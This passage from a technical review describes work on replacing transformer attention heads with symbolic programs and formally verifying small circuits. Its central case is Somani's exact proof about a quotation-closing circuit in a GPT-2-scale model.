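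These replies address the worry about quality better than the worry about proofs. None of the larger models has been verified, and Somani reports that direct verification is intractable even for circuits from the GPT-2-scale model with BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU. Somani attributes this to the remaining products in attention, the many linear pieces of sparsemax and BandNorm, and the model's width and sequence length. Removing normalisation eliminates only one of these causes, so Somani also replaces selected attention heads with program heads, whose symbolic rules contain no query-key product.

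## Replacing attention heads with symbolic programs

A program head takes its attention weights from an explicit rule about the tokens in the prompt and their positions, and computes no queries or keys. For closing a quotation, a suitable rule is "attend to the most recent opening quotation mark". If that mark is the third token of a prompt, the rule gives it a weight of 1 and all other tokens a weight of 0, and the head's output at the last position is

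$$o = \sum_j a_j W_V x_j = W_V x_3 .$$

The symbolic program computes the attention weights from the tokens themselves, so for a given prompt the weights are constants and the head's output is linear in the token vectors. The head no longer multiplies queries by keys to get scores, and it multiplies the values by fixed numbers rather than variable weights. Perturbing the token vectors cannot change the weights.

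### Models built or trained as programs

The idea of describing attention as a program goes back to *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), which introduced RASP, a small programming language designed to match what a transformer layer can do. Its "select" operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, as attention weights do. Its "aggregate" operation averages a quantity over the marked positions, like the weighted sum of values. For example, a program can compute the fraction of x's so far by selecting all positions up to the current one and averaging a number that is 1 for the letter x and 0 otherwise. On the input "xacx" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

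*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. For the fraction program, it produces a model with 14 numbers per token, in which one attention head and one feed-forward block perform the whole computation. The compiled models have no layer normalisation. Lindner and colleagues wanted to test interpretability methods on models with a known mechanism, and did not use the models for proofs.

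In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen learned the programs from data instead. During training, they restricted the weights to those that correspond to a valid RASP program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this restriction ensures that attention is hard and that variables take values from fixed categories. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a tool that encodes Transformer Programs as logical formulas for the SMT solver Z3.

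Jiang and colleagues, whose proofs for inputs of every length were discussed earlier, search for C-RASP programs directly instead of starting from a transformer. Their search changes one rule at a time and occasionally accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. For balanced brackets, the best program it found from examples alone classified 99.5% of held-out strings correctly. When the search also had a correct reference program, each failed equivalence check returned a string on which the candidate and the reference differed, which the search added to its examples for the next round. After 21 rounds, which took about 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking, it found a program provably equivalent to the reference. In a harder test, the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only strings that a reference program accepts. The search found such a program for 11 of 18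 languages within the time limit.

Extracting such a program from an ordinary trained model is harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., ICML 2026) starts with an exact translation, in which each token and each position is represented by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are two such vectors, the score $e_a^\top A\, e_b$ is the entry $A_{ab}$ of a table, so the query-key product in the first layer becomes a lookup. The translation requires a model in which linear maps can replace layer normalisation, and the program's size grows exponentially with the model's depth.

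To get a readable program, researchers remove parts that have little effect and substitute simple operations where possible. They count the result as faithful if it gives the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. Simplification worked on small models that handled inputs longer than those they were trained on, and failed on models that could not handle longer inputs. A proof about the simplified program would not carry over to the model, because the two may disagree on up to 10% of inputs.

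### Python programs for existing heads

In the preprint *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked with much larger models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories, then asked a language model to write a Python function for each head that predicts its patterns from the text alone. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total.

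To score a program with predicted weights $\hat a_{ij}$ against the real weights $a_{ij}$, they divide the overlap by the combined total:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})} .$$

If a head splits its attention 0.7 to 0.3 and the program predicts 1 to 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, even though the program picked the right token. The main text gives an average score of 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, using the best program in the library for each head, but an appendix table gives 61% and 67%. For about 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head.

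Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16%, and replacing 30% to 40% did not significantly reduce scores on question-answering tests. These results are weaker evidence for the programs than they seem, because many heads attend mostly to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting the best-matched heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did, until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Beyond that point replacement did better than deletion, as it did at every level tested on the other two models in the perplexity comparison.

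Hayes and colleagues did not prove anything about these models, and their programs would be awkward to verify because they may call spaCy, a language-processing library whose parsers are usually trained neural networks. A proof about a program that calls one of these parsers would have to cover the parser too.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Circuits are easier to turn into programs if the model is simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 small tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

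One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or vector entry, and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive on both kinds of mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the mark and copies its type. This is the tractable case of a fixed query, because the query at the last token is a positive constant and the score depends only on the key.

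Another circuit shows how such an explanation can predict errors. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to tell nested lists from flat ones. A long list dilutes the average, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model closes long nested lists with too few brackets, an error that a proof covering only short lists would have missed.

These models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time. It is less certain that the pruned circuits describe what the whole model does. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main result but also applies the pruning method to a nonsense task,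 in which the model must follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". Pruning produced a circuit that was over 95% accurate on this task with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

Layer normalisation is part of the problem because it can make a weak signal look like a complete mechanism. Pruning removes most of the contributions to the final vector, which shortens it, and the last normalisation then scales up what is left. In the post, fixing the scales at the unpruned model's values made the circuits much larger.

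### Four properties of a circuit

Somani asks for proofs, rather than averages, about circuits. The tasks are to close a quotation with a single or double mark, and to close a bracket with a square or curly one. For a circuit $C$ and a prompt $x$, let $d(C, x)$ be whichever of the two candidate symbols has the higher score, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Let $P$ be a short reference program that gives the right symbol, $D$ a finite list of prompts, and $C - e$ the circuit with connection $e$ set to zero.

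| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | $d(C,x) = P(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$ |
| Invariance | $d(C,x) = d(C,x')$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ in $D$ differ only in ways declared irrelevant |
| Edge necessity | For every connection $e$ there is an $x$ in $D$ with $d(C,x) \ne d(C-e,x)$ |
| Robustness | For every $x$ in $D$, the choice stays the same when each entry of the final vector changes by up to $\epsilon$ |

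Somani first proved all four for both tasks in a model with about 8,000 parameters, and then replaced the attention heads in its circuits with programs. After further training on the task, the model gave the right answers but bypassed the programs, so removing them made no difference. Penalising this for each head moved the mechanism to another head. The circuits depended on their programs only after Somani used a third training objective and replaced that other head as well. The programs roughly halved the size of the encoding, from about 66,000 logical assertions per connection in a model without normalisation to 31,000.

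### The search for exact circuits at GPT-2 scale

The large experiment uses the model described in the previous section, which is the size of GPT-2 small and has sparsemax attention and no normalisation. Somani looked for a small circuit that makes the right choice on every prompt, and tested each candidate once on prompts not used to select it. After each round, Somani added the test prompts to the selection set.

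| Round | Prompts for selection | New test prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quote circuit had 17 connections and failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit was exact, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads, so the search had isolated almost nothing. Both tasks consist of finding an opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference probably lies in how this model happens to spread the two behaviours over its heads. The results also show that a circuit can be right on hundreds of new prompts without being exact.

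Direct verification was intractable even for the small quote circuit, so Somani built an exact circuit instead of searching for one. The new input set is all 1,280 prompts from the last round, half with single and half with double quotation marks. This left no prompts for testing, and Somani does not claim that the circuit works on other prompts.

### Installing a program and freezing the rest

The quote circuit contained two attention heads, number 11 in layer 7 and number 0 in layer 9. For each head, Somani searched for a rule that preserved the right choice on all 1,280 prompts, using a restricted language of rules about token identities and positions. The rule replaced the head's query and key matrices, while the value and output matrices, which determine what the head reads and writes, stayed in place.

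Training the whole model to use these programs failed. Two runs of 10,000 steps did not reach exact agreement. A later run did, but the resulting model made the same choices with both programs removed. Somani then tested the model from before any program was installed. With both heads switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%). With the whole selected circuit switched off, it chose correctly on 710, not far above the 640 expected from always choosing the same mark. The model therefore already had a backup route around the two heads, and training had only extended it to the last 24 prompts.

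The solution was to freeze every weight outside the program heads. Let $\theta$ be the trainable weights inside these heads and $M_\theta$ the resulting model. If $L$ denotes switching the program heads off, then for every input

$$L(M_{\theta})(x) = L(M_{\theta_0})(x),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. Whatever training does to $\theta$ disappears when the heads are off, so it cannot create a new route around them. Somani recorded cryptographic hashes of the frozen weights to show that they had not changed. This guarantee does not remove the old backup route, and the model still makes 1,256 correct choices without the program heads.

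Before training, the model with the programs installed made 23 errors, all among the 24 prompts that the backup route did not cover. Training just two numbers, one output strength per head, corrected them. The final version trains the value and output matrices, which gave slightly better perplexity on ordinary text than training the two numbers. Its perplexity was 25.57, compared with 24.67 for the model before the programs were installed, an increase in loss of about 0.036.

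Head 0 of layer 9 turned out to be unnecessary. Somani had required in advance that each head be individually necessary, and openly changed this criterion after the result. The final circuit uses one program head and has three connections:

$$\text{embedding} \;\to\; \text{first feed-forward block} \;\to\; \text{program head} \;\to\; \text{output scores}.$$

The string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model works in broadly the same way. An early block detects the type of quotation mark, and a later head copies it.

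### The proof on 1,280 prompts

For each prompt, the token vectors are known and the program fixes the attention weights. The only remaining nonlinearity is the feed-forward block's LeakyReLU. Exact rational arithmetic gives the sign of each LeakyReLU input, which determines the linear piece that applies. The verifier can then reduce the whole circuit to two exact fractions, the scores of the single mark and the double mark, and compare them.

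Somani verified all four properties in 66.61 seconds. An earlier encoding, which kept the intermediate quantities as variables for a solver, had needed about 494 seconds just to build the formula for one prompt. The circuit chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, and each of the three connections was necessary for 640 of them. Robustness held for $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the largest safe change per entry ranged from 0.0151 to 0.0364 across prompts.

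The proof covers one task and a fixed list of prompts, for a circuit in a model whose attention, normalisation and feed-forward units had all been altered. It holds in exact rational arithmetic but not for every floating-point execution, and only for the circuit with every other part of the model set to zero. The full model made the same 1,280 choices when Somani ran it, but this agreement was measured rather than proved.

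The certified robustness is probably too small to prove that the full model makes the same choice as the circuit. If the rest of the model changed every entry of the final vector by less than 0.015, the two choices would provably match. However, the entries near the model's output have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the other 143 heads and the remaining feed-forward blocks almost certainly contribute changes larger than 0.015.

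### Would enumeration have been enough?

There are only 1,280 prompts, so all of them can be run. Somani accepts that doing so establishes which symbol the circuit chooses for each prompt, but argues that the framework also provides witnesses that each connection is necessary, exact invariance, robustness to continuous changes, and a chain of evidence from the stored weights to the result.

Edge necessity is a weak part of this reply. A witness is a prompt on which removing a connection changes the circuit's choice, and running the circuit with each connection removed in turn takes only 3,840 runs. The result was also nearly certain in advance, because the three connections form a single chain. Cutting any of them stops information about the type of mark from reaching the output, so the circuit makes the same choice every time. That choice is wrong for exactly half of a balanced list, which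 accounts for the 640 witnesses per connection. Invariance also adds little, because a circuit that always agrees with the reference program has the same invariances.

Enumeration cannot prove robustness, because it cannot cover infinitely many vectors. But this model has no final normalisation, so the inequality from the previous section gives the largest safe change exactly, with one division per prompt. The solver's search took no measurable time, and the perturbation again enters only after the attention head. The objection is therefore largely right for this result, because ordinary runs in exact arithmetic and a short formula would establish the same facts.

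The method could support a stronger claim than the one Somani made. The embedding and the feed-forward block treat each position separately, so if the rule always selects a single token, the circuit's answer depends only on that token and its position. With ten tokens that contain a quotation mark and 1,024 positions, checking 10,240 cases would cover every prompt in which the rule selects one of those tokens, and there are far too many such prompts to list. One would then have to prove that the short program implementing the rule selects the right token. Somani did not attempt this proof. It would have to exclude some prompts, because Somani reports that the circuit fails on a three-token input outside the list.

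Somani also suggests that the approach might work on ordinary models with softmax attention, because the proof never has to encode the frozen remainder. The planned next test is the bracket task, which would show whether a program head can concentrate a behaviour that the search found only with all 144 heads.

### A surrogate in place of the circuit

Somani also describes a weaker method that leaves the model unchanged. It trains a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate a circuit on a simplified set of inputs. A search then generates a short symbolic program, and a solver looks for an input on which the program and the surrogate disagree. Solvers handle ReLU networks well, so this check is easy even if the original circuit is hard to encode.

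Somani tried this on two circuits from the weight-sparse models. For bracket counting, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate agree on the whole simplified set. For quotation marks, the program matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the quotation with a double mark, while both the surrogate and the original circuit used a single one. The program gave the answer a reader would expect, so the counterexample reveals odd behaviour in the circuit as well as an error in the explanation.

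A proof about a surrogate extends to the circuit only if the two agree on every input the proof covers. One way to check this is to run the circuit on all of those inputs, but that produces a complete table of its outputs, and the program could be compared with the table directly, without a surrogate. If there are too many inputs to run, the agreement between surrogate and circuit needs its own proof, which brings back the original problem of encoding attention.
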